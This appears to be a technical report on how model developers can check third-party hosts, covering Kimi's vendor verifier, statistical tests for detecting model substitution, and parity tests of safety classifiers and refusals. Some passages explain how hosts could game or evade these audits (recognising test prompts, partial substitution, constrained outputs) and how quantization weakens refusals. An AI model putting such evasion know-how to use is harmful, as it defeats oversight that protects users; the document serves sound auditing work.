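A perfect score isn't a realistic requirement, because even Moonshot's own services differ. In the results that vLLM reproduces, Moonshot's Turbo service made 1,301 tool calls and its standard service made 1,286. The two must have made different decisions on at least 15 requests, and probably more, since differences in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

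A hypothetical test shows how much room the pass mark leaves. In this test, the model always calls a tool on 1,000 requests, does so half the time on another 600, and never does on the rest. Two runs of the same faithful service would each make about 1,300 calls and agree on about 1,150 of them, for an F1 of 0.88. If a host sent 29% of its traffic to a faulty server that never calls a tool, its F1 would be about 0.73, so it could still just pass.

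EvalScope also reports the raw number of tool calls, which in this example would be about 920 instead of 1,300, a difference large enough that a developer should notice it. A developer could also set a stricter pass mark by running its own service against the recorded answers several times to see how low a faithful deployment scores.

The other main measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose contents match the tool's required format. In the conversation about the image, the search tool needs a list of queries, so a call that supplied a single piece of text would fail. Both measures are necessary. vLLM's repaired setup attempted about as many calls as Moonshot's service, so it could have scored well on F1 even though roughly a quarter of its calls were invalid.

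Schema accuracy still shows only that a call has the right form. A well-formed search for the wrong flight would pass. A search call with six queries would also pass, because the tool's five-query limit is in its written description but not in its machine-readable format. EvalScope's dataset keeps the full contents of Moonshot's calls so that later versions of the test can compare them, but the current scores don't include this comparison.

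### The six checks of the Kimi Vendor Verifier

Hosts can get more than tool calls wrong. Moonshot AI released a broader set of six checks, called the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its Kimi K2.6 model.

| Check | Task | Fault that Moonshot wants to catch | Score on Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with permitted and forbidden settings | Failure to enforce the required sampling settings | Hosts must pass every test |
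| OCRBench | Reading text in images; takes about five minutes | Basic failures in image handling | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about many kinds of image | Mistakes in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers | Memory errors and damage from quantization | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | The tool-call test described above | Wrong decisions about tools; badly formed calls | Recorded answers serve as the baseline |
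| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Moonshot names no particular fault | Not listed |

The pre-verification check works because Moonshot requires fixed values for certain settings, such as the temperature. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* implements it with 55 tiny requests that cover five settings in several configurations. Each request asks the model to say only "OK". A correct host accepts the default value of each setting and returns an error for any other. If a host silently accepts a different temperature, customers may get worse answers without knowing why.

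EvalScope counts timeouts and server failures separately, so an unreliable host can't pass by returning an error for every request. But the check shows only which settings the host accepts from customers. A host could refuse every request for a temperature of 0.5 while still running the model at 0.5. The check also enforces a rule specific to Kimi, so a service that lets customers choose the temperature would fail even if it ran the model perfectly at the default.

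The mathematics check uses long answers because small errors accumulate. As a model writes, the serving software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. If a cache fault ruined an answer once in every 100,000 tokens on average, almost all 500-token answers would be intact, but only about 61% of 50,000-token answers would be. Moonshot allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer in this check, so the check can catch faults that a short benchmark would almost never trigger.

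Moonshot also reports the average of 32 attempts at each problem. The contest has 30 problems, so the score comes from 960 answers. At an accuracy of 98.4%, chance would typically move the average by about 0.4 percentage points. With one attempt per problem, it would move by about 2.3 points, so a host whose careless quantization lowered its score by two points could easily look normal.

Moonshot AI ran the full set in about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. That is little computing time for a company that rents out large models, which could reasonably repeat the checks whenever it changes its serving software. The checks would be less practical for a customer paying by the token. The mathematics check alone could use up to 94 million tokens if every answer reached the limit, though most wouldn't.

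Outsiders also can't run all six checks. Moonshot hasn't released its SWE-Bench setup because the test needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can run code. This gap matters because programming tasks involve many tool calls in sequence, and Moonshot notes that tool errors compound in such tasks. The company says it is looking for lighter tests of the same kind.

### The trade-off in publishing a test

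A host that wants to run the model correctly can look at the exact requests it failed, repair its software and try again. Moonshot AI also gives hosts early access to test models, so they can find faults before customers do. It works with the teams behind vLLM and two other serving programs, SGLang and KTransformers, to fix the causes. One repair in vLLM can help every host that installs the new version.

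A host may not be able to locate a fault from a score alone. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* sorts failures by their likely cause. NVIDIA uses these probes to test Dynamo, its program for serving models, but a model developer could use the same method. If raw tool-call text appears in an answer, the parser is probably at fault. If the service responds normally but doesn't carry out the task, NVIDIA suspects the model or the engine that runs it. NVIDIA counts timeouts separately and leaves unclear cases for someone to inspect.

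Publishing the tests also limits what a developer can claim about its competitors. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, and when it announced the K2 Thinking test, it cited an evaluation by the firm Andon Labs as confirmation that its own official service is better at tool calls. A host that thinks its grade is unfair can rerun the published requests and dispute it, so customers don't have to rely only on a competitor's judgment.

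Publishing the test requests means a dishonest host can recognise them and give them special treatment. EvalScope distributes 2,000 of them, half of the test set, together with Moonshot's recorded decisions. If Moonshot keeps the other half private, it could compare a host's scores on the two halves, and a large gap would be suspicious.

A host can also improve its score through good engineering that doesn't make its version of the model more faithful. For example, it can restrict the model's output so that every tool call fits the required format, much as Moonshot's own Enforcer limits the tool names. This would push schema accuracy close to 100% even if the host had heavily quantized the model, so the score would then be very weak evidence about the weights.

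Hosts will probably face more pressure to do well on the tests. Moonshot AI plans a public leaderboard of hosts and expects the publicity to make them take accuracy more seriously. That seems likely for hosts with accidental faults, which could lose customers over a poor score and know how to fix it. But the leaderboard also increases the reward for gaming the tests, and Moonshot has few other ways to influence hosts. A company that hosts Kimi can fail all six checks and keep selling the model, whereas Anthropic can write safeguards and testing rights into a contract with a cloud company.

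## Can outputs alone show which model a host is running?

Moonshot's tests measure how well a host's copy of a model does particular tasks, but a different model could do some of them equally well. A developer may also want to know whether the answers come from its model. If it can't see the host's logs, it has to work this out from the answers.

Most research on this problem takes the perspective of a customer who suspects that the host has substituted a cheaper model. The methods vary widely in what they can detect, and the simplest detect only crude substitutions.

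### Names, style and benchmark scores

The easiest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions 500 times each to original and 8-bit versions of four open-weight models. The answers identified at most the model's family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Answers about size or precision were right less than 5% of the time, and were often refusals or made-up figures. A host can also change the answers through the system prompt. When the researchers wrote there that the model was Llama, from Meta, three models from other developers were correctly identified by their answers much less often.

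A tester can instead train a classifier to recognise each model's style. Cai and colleagues report that earlier classifiers told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of the same family with about 80%. To see whether the method could detect quantization, they trained four kinds of classifier to distinguish a model from its 8-bit copy, using 10,000 answers from each version. On new answers, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance.

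Benchmark scores were little better at telling the models apart. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. If a host doesn't disclose its temperature, that setting could also explain a slightly low score, even if the host is running the right model.

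### Comparing the distribution of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the host's full answers with the reference's. The tester chooses a collection of prompts, draws $N$ of them at random for each service, and collects one answer to each. Let $P(y \mid x)$ and $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the reference and the host, respectively, give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The null hypothesis is again that $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$ for every prompt in the collection, and the alternative is that they differ on at least one.

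The difficulty is the number of possible answers. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens to choose from at every step, so two samples of 50-token answers may not have a single answer in common, even if both come from the same model. The test therefore needs a measure of partial similarity, called a kernel. Gao and colleagues use one related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

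$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

$L$ is the maximum length, and the software pads shorter answers with a special token. The test compares answers only if they respond to the same prompt. From these similarities it computes a distance between the two services, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt this is

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

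The distance is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two host answers, minus twice the average similarity between a reference answer and a host answer. If the services behave identically, all three averages are equal, so the distance is zero.

As a toy example, suppose a tester asks each service when the Lisbon flight leaves and collects four answers from each. Each word counts as one token.

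| Reference | Host |
|---|---|
| leaves at noon | departs around ten |
| leaves at noon | departs around noon |
| leaves at ten | departs at ten |
| departs at noon | departs around ten |

Two different reference answers agree at 2 of the 3 positions on average, and so do two different host answers. A reference answer and a host answer agree at 0.875 positions on average, so the estimated distance is $2 + 2 - 2 \times 0.875 = 2.25$.

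To find out whether 2.25 is surprisingly large, the tester can use a permutation test. If the services are identical, the labels "reference" and "host" are arbitrary. The tester pools the eight answers, splits them into two new groups of four, and recalculates the distance. There are 70 ways to do this, and only the original split and the same split with the labels swapped give a distance as large as 2.25. The p-value, which is the share of splits at least as extreme as the one observed, is $2/70$, or about 0.03. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag this host. With more answers, there are too many splits to try them all, so the software takes a random sample of perhaps 1,000.

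With plenty of reference answers, the tester can instead repeatedly draw both groups from the reference and record how large the distance gets by chance. The longer version of the paper, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), notes that the permutation test may have less power than this method. It also proves that the Hamming version can miss real differences, because that version compares only how often each token appears at each position. If the reference answers "Monday morning" half the time and "Friday evening" the other half, while the host splits evenly between "Monday evening" and "Friday morning", the distance is zero even though the two never give the same answer. Other kernels avoid this problem, but in the experiments they needed many more answers to detect a typical fault.

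Gao and colleagues tested the method on models that they had quantized or watermarked themselves (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that makes text traceable). With 25 prompts from Wikipedia and about ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but power varied widely between faults. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B in a harder version of the test, which compares characters rather than tokens because hosts usually return text.

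| What answered in place of Llama 3.1 8B | Power |
|---|---|
| The same model at 4 bits | 100% |
| The same model at 8 bits | 7% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model | 75% |
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini, from other developers | 100% |

The test flags an 8-bit copy 7% of the time, barely more often than it flags the original model. Cai and colleagues got similar results with their version of the test, which had less than 20% power against 8-bit copies of smaller models, and usually close to 5%.

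The test detected fine-tuning well, which matters because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples and tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. The test's power exceeded 50% after one pass through the examples, even when they were all programming tasks.

### The 2024 survey of Llama hosts

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services that nine companies offered for four Llama models. Since they didn't know what precision each host had promised, they flagged a service only if its answers differed both from those Meta's weights gave at 32 bits and from those they gave at 16 bits. They flagged 11 of the 31: all four of Perplexity's services, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Auditing one service on one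 set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

A flag in this survey shows that the answers were different but not why. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference answers, and a changed sampling setting could cause that as easily as another model could. The researchers also had to guess which prompt template the hosts used. For the Llama 3.1 models, they worked out from the hosts' reported prompt token counts that the default template was wrong, and switched to the Llama 3 one.

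The passes are hard to interpret too. Together had disclosed that it quantized models, and all its services still passed, as one would expect from a test with so little power against mild quantization. (Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that no host learned of the work before publication.)

A large distance doesn't always mean worse answers. On programming tasks, differences in distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. The results also describe services as they were more than two years ago. Anyscale, one of the nine companies, shut its service down while the researchers were collecting data.

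### When the host substitutes only some answers

A host that sends only some requests to another model is much harder to catch. Suppose it substitutes a share $\varepsilon$ of its answers. Every difference between its average behaviour and the reference then shrinks by the factor $\varepsilon$, and because MMD is a squared distance,

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q_\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^2 \,\text{MMD}(P, R)$$

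where $R$ is the substitute and $Q_\varepsilon$ the mixture. A host that substitutes 20% of its answers produces only 4% of the distance that a complete swap would.

Cai and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed answers from 8-bit copies into genuine ones, using larger models on which the distribution test had started out reasonably strong. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test's power had fallen to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it could no longer help detect whether the host was cheating.

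If a host substitutes another model for only a share of requests, testers can make up for this by sending more requests. For a test based on averages, halving that share roughly quadruples the number needed. Several newer tests use a better approach, looking for individual answers that the promised model would almost never give.

### Comparing token probabilities

When a host returns log probabilities, each one is far more informative than a sampled word. Suppose the reference version gives a token a probability of 50% and the host's version gives it 52%. A tester who sees only the sampled words needs about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the tester can also see the probability, one answer is enough, as long as rounding differences are much smaller than two percentage points.

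The tester has to allow for those rounding differences. Cai and colleagues ran the same weights with different serving software and on two types of Nvidia chip, and the log probabilities varied slightly, even for the first few tokens. In a related experiment, they sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several hosts and to their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. None of the hosts' answers matched the local ones exactly. A developer can set a tolerance by running its own weights on the software and chips its hosts use.

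Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods, able to detect even quantization, though still not accurate enough alone. A host can defeat it simply by not returning the numbers. A customer can do little about that, but a developer could make log probabilities for its own tests a condition of the contract. (If the host also shares the random seed behind each draw, the developer can check individual tokens more strictly.)

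### Scoring the host's text with the developer's weights

A tester who has the weights can get much of this information from plain text. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run each of the host's answers through their own copy of the promised model and record the probability it assigns to every token. Their test, developed at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for answers that the promised model would be very unlikely to produce.

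If $q_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$, its surprisal is $s_t = -\log q_t$. Some surprise is normal, so the test subtracts $H_t$, the average surprisal the model expects at that position, and divides by the typical size of chance variation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal at position $t$. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the model would pick its most likely token 90% of the time and one alternative the other 10%. A typical answer uses the alternative at three positions. An answer that uses it at nine has a score of $z = (9-3)/\sqrt{30 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 3.7$, and the test treats any answer with a score above 3 as atypical.

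An honest host that samples at an unusually high temperature would also produce surprising answers. So before counting, the test finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores add up to roughly zero and recalculates the scores at that temperature. This mostly cancels a change that affects every answer, but a few answers from another model still stand out.

Finally, the test compares the number of atypical answers with a threshold. Mei and colleagues generated honest answers under 16 to 19 configurations they considered legitimate, which varied in temperature, sampling limits, system prompt and precision. They set the threshold so that the false alarm rate was at most 5% under every configuration. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers are atypical.

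The researchers checked the false-alarm rate on 26 apparently honest services for two open-weight models. To measure how often the test detects substitution, they mixed in real answers from cheaper models. The table shows the results for the main substitute in each case, when it supplied 10% of the answers.

| Promised model and answer length | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest service, 200 requests |
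|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 33% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 69% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 30 tokens | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 400 tokens | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer cases. This fits the calculation above, in which a 10% share reduces the distance to 1% of its full size.

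The substitute in both Qwen rows is the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by an outside company. When Mei and colleagues used long answers from the same older release on its developer's own platform, the power was zero, even with 400 requests. It reached only 7% when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. So even when the promised model and the substitute stay the same, the power can depend on how the substitute is served.

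API-TAIL is also a poor test for quantization, largely because it deliberately treats 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations. It almost never flagged the three Qwen services that use 4-bit weights. On long answers, it flagged 4-bit Gemma services in 2% to 53% of audits, though some of those services also ignored the requested temperature. A developer that hasn't authorised 4-bit weights would have to remove them from the legitimate configurations and measure the test's power again.

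### Questions that separate one model from another

Other tests published in 2026 choose their questions more carefully and don't need the weights. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about numerical facts near the limit of what a model knows. Most models get common facts right, so those questions don't distinguish them. On very obscure facts, a model gives a different answer each time. For some facts in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one that other models don't share. For example, a model might always give 1887 as the opening year of a small railway station that opened in 1891.

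To build the test, the researchers have the reference model propose candidate facts, ask about each one several times under slightly different settings, and keep those with a stable answer. They then ask the reference all the questions again to see how often it disagrees with its own earlier answers. From this they calculate a cautious upper limit, $p_0$, on the reference's true rate of disagreement. If the host differs on $k$ of $n$ questions, the p-value is

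$$\Pr(X \geq k), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

The test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 questions, and the reference's own answers differed between runs on 1.3% of them, or about three. That puts $p_0$ at about 4.4%, so the test flags a host only if its answers differ from the reference's on 16 or more questions. This wide margin protects honest hosts. But a host that sent 10% of its requests to a model that missed 40% of the questions would differ on only about 12 and would usually pass.

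In trials of complete swaps across 16 commercial models, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a host, and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. To detect partial substitution, Fang and colleagues ask each question twice and compare the results in batches. In simulations, this version caught 95% of cheating hosts once the substituted share reached between 15% and 55%, depending on the pair of models.

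Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, make use of the fact that language models are bad at being random. Their test, IRIS, asks for random digits or coin flips, and a classifier learns each model's habits from features such as repeated symbols. To detect partial substitution, the test looks for tells, meaning answers that the promised model would hardly ever give. If the substitute produces a tell with probability $q$, the number of requests needed to see at least one, with a probability of missing them all no greater than $\delta$, is

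$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

Suppose 10% of answers come from a substitute model, and half of those are tells, meaning answers the promised model would almost never give. A tester who sends 60 requests then has a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell. If the substitute's share is 1%, the same chance takes 600 requests, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the share. If the two models are too similar for the substitute to produce tells, the number needed grows faster, with the inverse square of the share.

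Before contacting the suspect host, IRIS uses a small trial to estimate how many requests it will need. With 80 requests and 30% substitution, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers 218 pairs of models and excludes 54 for which the distinguishing signals were too weak, many of them close relatives. A host that wants to hide a swap would probably choose a close relative, so the excluded pairs may matter most. IRIS can also estimate the share of requests sent to the substitute, typically to within about four percentage points if the substitute is among the models it has already sampled.

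A relay test from October 2026 makes do with even simpler questions. Relays are companies that resell access to other firms' models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five questions that ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. They ask the reference each question 1,000 times and the relay 50 times, and compare the frequencies of the choices with a standard chi-squared test. This produces five p-values, which they combine with the formula

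$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

The tangent becomes very large when a p-value is close to zero, so one revealing question can decide the result. If the five p-values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined p-value is about 0.005, although four of the questions showed nothing unusual.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 current models. The average p-value was around 0.5 to 0.6 when the host ran the promised model, and between 0.0001 and 0.001 in most substitutions. The weakest result, about 0.005, came when Tencent's Hy3 was substituted for GLM-5.3. For four of the promised models, the researchers estimated that an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The 240 cases were all complete swaps between distinct models,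 though, and none involved a lower-precision copy of the promised model. The results for partial substitution come from simulations.

### A different model or different settings?

A test that ignores settings such as temperature and system prompt suits customers better than developers. A customer who suspects a model swap could otherwise falsely accuse an honest host that had only chosen different settings. A developer may want to know about such a change, because its own test results apply to particular settings.

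Fang and colleagues compared several tests under six configurations with different system prompts, temperatures and reference documents. Their own test raised no false alarms in 30 honest cases and caught all 60 substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test also caught all 60, but flagged 29 of the 30 honest cases. That would make it useless to a customer, but a developer would consider those flags correct because the host's settings weren't the intended ones.

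The random-choice tests fall in between. IRIS is designed to be largely insensitive to changes in temperature. But when Zhang and colleagues compared several hosts of the same open-weight model, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software. Miao and colleagues found that for some models, even a minor configuration change caused their test to reject an honest service.

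A developer could use these differences to narrow down the cause. If a host's answers fail a strict comparison of distributions but pass the knowledge questions, the host is probably running the right model with the wrong settings or at lower precision. If they fail both, a different model becomes much more likely.

It is hard to say which test is best overall, because the papers on API-TAIL, IRIS and KBF each report that their method beats the earlier ones it was compared with. Fang and colleagues, for instance, found that IRIS flagged 4 of 16 honest services, or 25%, far more than the 1.7% reported in the IRIS paper. Researchers often have to adapt a rival method to a new setting and may not get its best performance. An independent comparison on real hosts would be more convincing.

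The newer tests have produced evidence that some resellers don't deliver what they sell. Fang and colleagues audited 28 services at six relay platforms and flagged seven, six of them selling Claude models. On seven platforms that offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, they flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. They caution that a flag doesn't establish the cause, but one would expect a link with price if relays were saving money. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of unofficial "shadow" services in which about 45.8% failed a check of their model's identity. Neither result is much evidence about the large cloud providers, whose incentives are different.

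### What a developer has that a customer lacks

A developer can run stronger versions of all these tests, partly because it has the weights. Customers can use API-TAIL only on open-weight models, but Anthropic could use it to score Claude's answers on Bedrock without needing log probabilities from Amazon.

A developer can also produce as many reference answers as it likes, so it can know the reference rate almost exactly. When a tester has to estimate both the reference rate and the host's rate from equally large samples, half of the uncertainty comes from the reference. The developer therefore needs only about half as many requests to the host for the same statistical power. It can also use its own deployment as the reference. Fang and colleagues used Amazon Bedrock's service as their reference for Claude Opus 4.6, so their audits couldn't have found a fault in Bedrock itself. Anthropic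 could compare Bedrock with its own deployment.

The developer's knowledge of the intended settings may help most. Mei and colleagues found that the Qwen developer's own service discourages repetition with a setting they hadn't at first expected. When they left such settings out of their list of legitimate configurations, the false-alarm rate for that service on short answers was 27%. Each configuration an outsider must allow for can raise the threshold and hide real faults. When the researchers removed the temperature adjustment, so that one threshold had to cover every plausible temperature, the test's power fell to zero in three of the four cases in the table above. A developer that has agreed with a host on one temperature, template and precision can test for exactly that combination.

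### How much a pass rules out

A pass is stronger evidence against a fault when the test has more power to detect that fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a host is sending a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model, and an 80% chance that it is honest. If the host passes API-TAIL with 200 short Qwen answers, where the power is 33%, the 20% falls only to about 15%. With short Gemma answers, where the power is 89%, it falls to about 3%.

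When faults are rare, no analysis can make up for a small sample. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a batch of 200 independent requests would have had a 20% chance of including no affected requests, in which case even a test that recognised every bad answer would have missed the bug.

A pass also applies only to the kind of prompt the tester used. In the 2024 survey, Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming and general instructions. If the host recognises the test prompts and treats them differently, a pass provides no evidence about other customers' traffic.

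Finally, similar answers don't prove that the weights are the same. The knowledge questions and the random choices each sample a small part of a model's behaviour, so a lightly modified copy could easily match the original on both. None of these tests targets the safeguards, so a host could pass them all with its safety classifiers switched off.

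## How can a developer check the safeguards and settings around the model?

Identical weights don't guarantee identical safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show. Without changing the weights, a host could lose a classifier in an upgrade, edit the system prompt or exempt a whole company from a safeguard instead of one team. Anthropic said in 2025 that an outage of its output classifiers in which harmful questions got answered would be worse than a period when a universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a field) was available.

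The most direct check is a parity test, in which the developer repeats some of its pre-release tests on the host's deployment and the reference deployment and compares the results.

### Running a parity test

The developer starts by choosing behaviours that its safety case relies on and that it measured before release.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Faults the test could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Harmful requests that a classifier should stop | Missing or outdated classifier; exemption on the wrong account |
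| Refusal | Harmful requests that the model itself should decline | Changed system prompt; damage from quantization; retrained weights |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Badly set classifier; extra instructions from the host |
| Tool use | Requests that led to a tool call before release | Faulty template or parser |

A developer needs to count blocked requests separately from the model's own refusals, because a combined total can hide a classifier that does nothing. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it won't help. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared two protected systems on 100 harmful requests. The first refused all 100, and the classifier produced 99 of those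 refusals. The second refused 91, and the classifier produced none of them. Error codes can help separate the two kinds of refusal. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, almost all the strict refusals from Anthropic's interface carried the same policy code.

Developers need over-refusal prompts, which are harmless but might be wrongly refused, because a deployment that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts. A typical one, from the test suite *aiXamine* (2025), asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). These prompts can also suggest which classifier a host is running. In Anthropic's rapid-response experiment, retraining the classifier raised its false positive rate on some harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. A host that still had the lower rate after such an update might not have installed it.

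The developer then sends the same prompts to both deployments over the same period, in random order and in fresh conversations. Both deployments should use the same system prompt, tools, sampling settings and length limit. The developer should run the main test from an ordinary customer account, and use a second, exempt account to check that the exemption covers only what it should.

The tester should also record which model answered. In coding tests described in *Permission Denied* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests sent to Claude Fable 5, because the service had a declared fallback to the older model. If a host set up the fallback differently, its customers could get different answers even if it ran the same Fable weights. Many services also report the input token count, which the tester should record. If the host has added 200 tokens of its own instructions, the count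 may well be about 200 higher than on the reference.

One grader should label all the answers without knowing which deployment produced them. The developer has to separate out the classifier blocks first, since the wording of an error message could reveal the host. Using the same grader for both deployments cancels its mistakes only if it makes them equally often on both. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had a judge model and a person label answers limited to 128 tokens. For one model, the judge labelled 21.1% of the answers harmful and the person 38.3%. They disagreed on 27.9% of the answers that hit the limit but only 12.9% of those that ended before it. A host with a shorter length limit could therefore appear to have different safeguards when only the limit differed.

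Finally, the developer compares the results prompt by prompt. A changed label on one prompt means little. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies of three small models got a different label from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates didn't change significantly. The developer should check whether more labels changed in one direction than the other. It can also run the reference twice and compare the results to see how many labels change when nothing is wrong.

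### How many prompts does it take to show that two deployments match?

Suppose the developer sends 200 harmful prompts to each deployment, and the reference blocks 198 while the host blocks 194. This difference isn't statistically significant, so the host might claim that the deployments match. But a host that really blocks 97% lets through three times as many harmful requests as one that blocks 99%, and a test this small would detect that fall only about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, with a 5% two-sided false-alarm rate, the developer needs

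$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 765$$

prompts per deployment. Here $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.97$ are the two block rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the power.

Even in a test of this size, failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the deployments are the same. An equivalence test instead starts by assuming that they differ. Before collecting any data, the developer sets a margin $m$, the largest difference it would treat as unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $m$ in either direction, and the developer concludes that the deployments match only if it can reject this hypothesis. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

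In the 200-prompt example, the interval for the fall in blocking runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. With a margin of 2 points, the host hasn't shown that it matches. With 765 prompts per deployment, a host that truly blocks 99% would pass about 98% of the time, and one that blocks 97% would pass about 5% of the time. (These figures are approximate, because a 99% block rate leaves only about eight failures to count. A developer should simulate the test before relying on them.)

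An equivalence test also keeps a developer from flagging a difference too small to matter. With 20,000 prompts per deployment, the difference between block rates of 99% and 98.7% would be statistically significant, but its confidence interval would still fit easily inside a 2-point margin.

The right margin depends on the behaviour. Kaya used 5 points for small models that already complied with a large share of harmful prompts. For a classifier that blocks 99% of harmful requests, a 5-point margin would allow the block rate to fall to 94%, letting through six times as many. Developers rarely state a margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

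Because both deployments receive the same prompts, the developer can often manage with fewer than the formula above suggests. If $p_d$ is the share of prompts on which the two deployments get different labels, an equivalence test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

prompts to give a truly matching host an 80% chance of passing. With labels changing on 10% of prompts, as for Kaya's 8-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a 2-point margin takes about 2,140 prompts and a 5-point margin about 340. Singh's published tables use 0.84 in place of 1.28. That gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, but an identical model would pass both only 60% of the time.

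These calculations treat the prompts as independent. Anthropic's 10,000 jailbreak prompts came from only 25 questions, so 765 of them would provide less information than 765 separate questions. The developer can allow for this by calculating the uncertainty over questions instead of prompts. It should also plan for the number of behaviours it tests. If each of four independent tests has 80% power, a faithful host will pass all four only 41% of the time.

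### What quantization does to refusals

Hosts often quantize a model, which lowers its numerical precision, and an ordinary quality benchmark may miss the effect on safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six open-weight models with higher-precision versions. In nine of the 45, answer quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In versions made with another family of methods at roughly 5 to 8 bits, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 percentage points.

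Kaya found that quantization can also make a model refuse more. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Quantization had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B in a different test, where Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. The model continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0% at full precision. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

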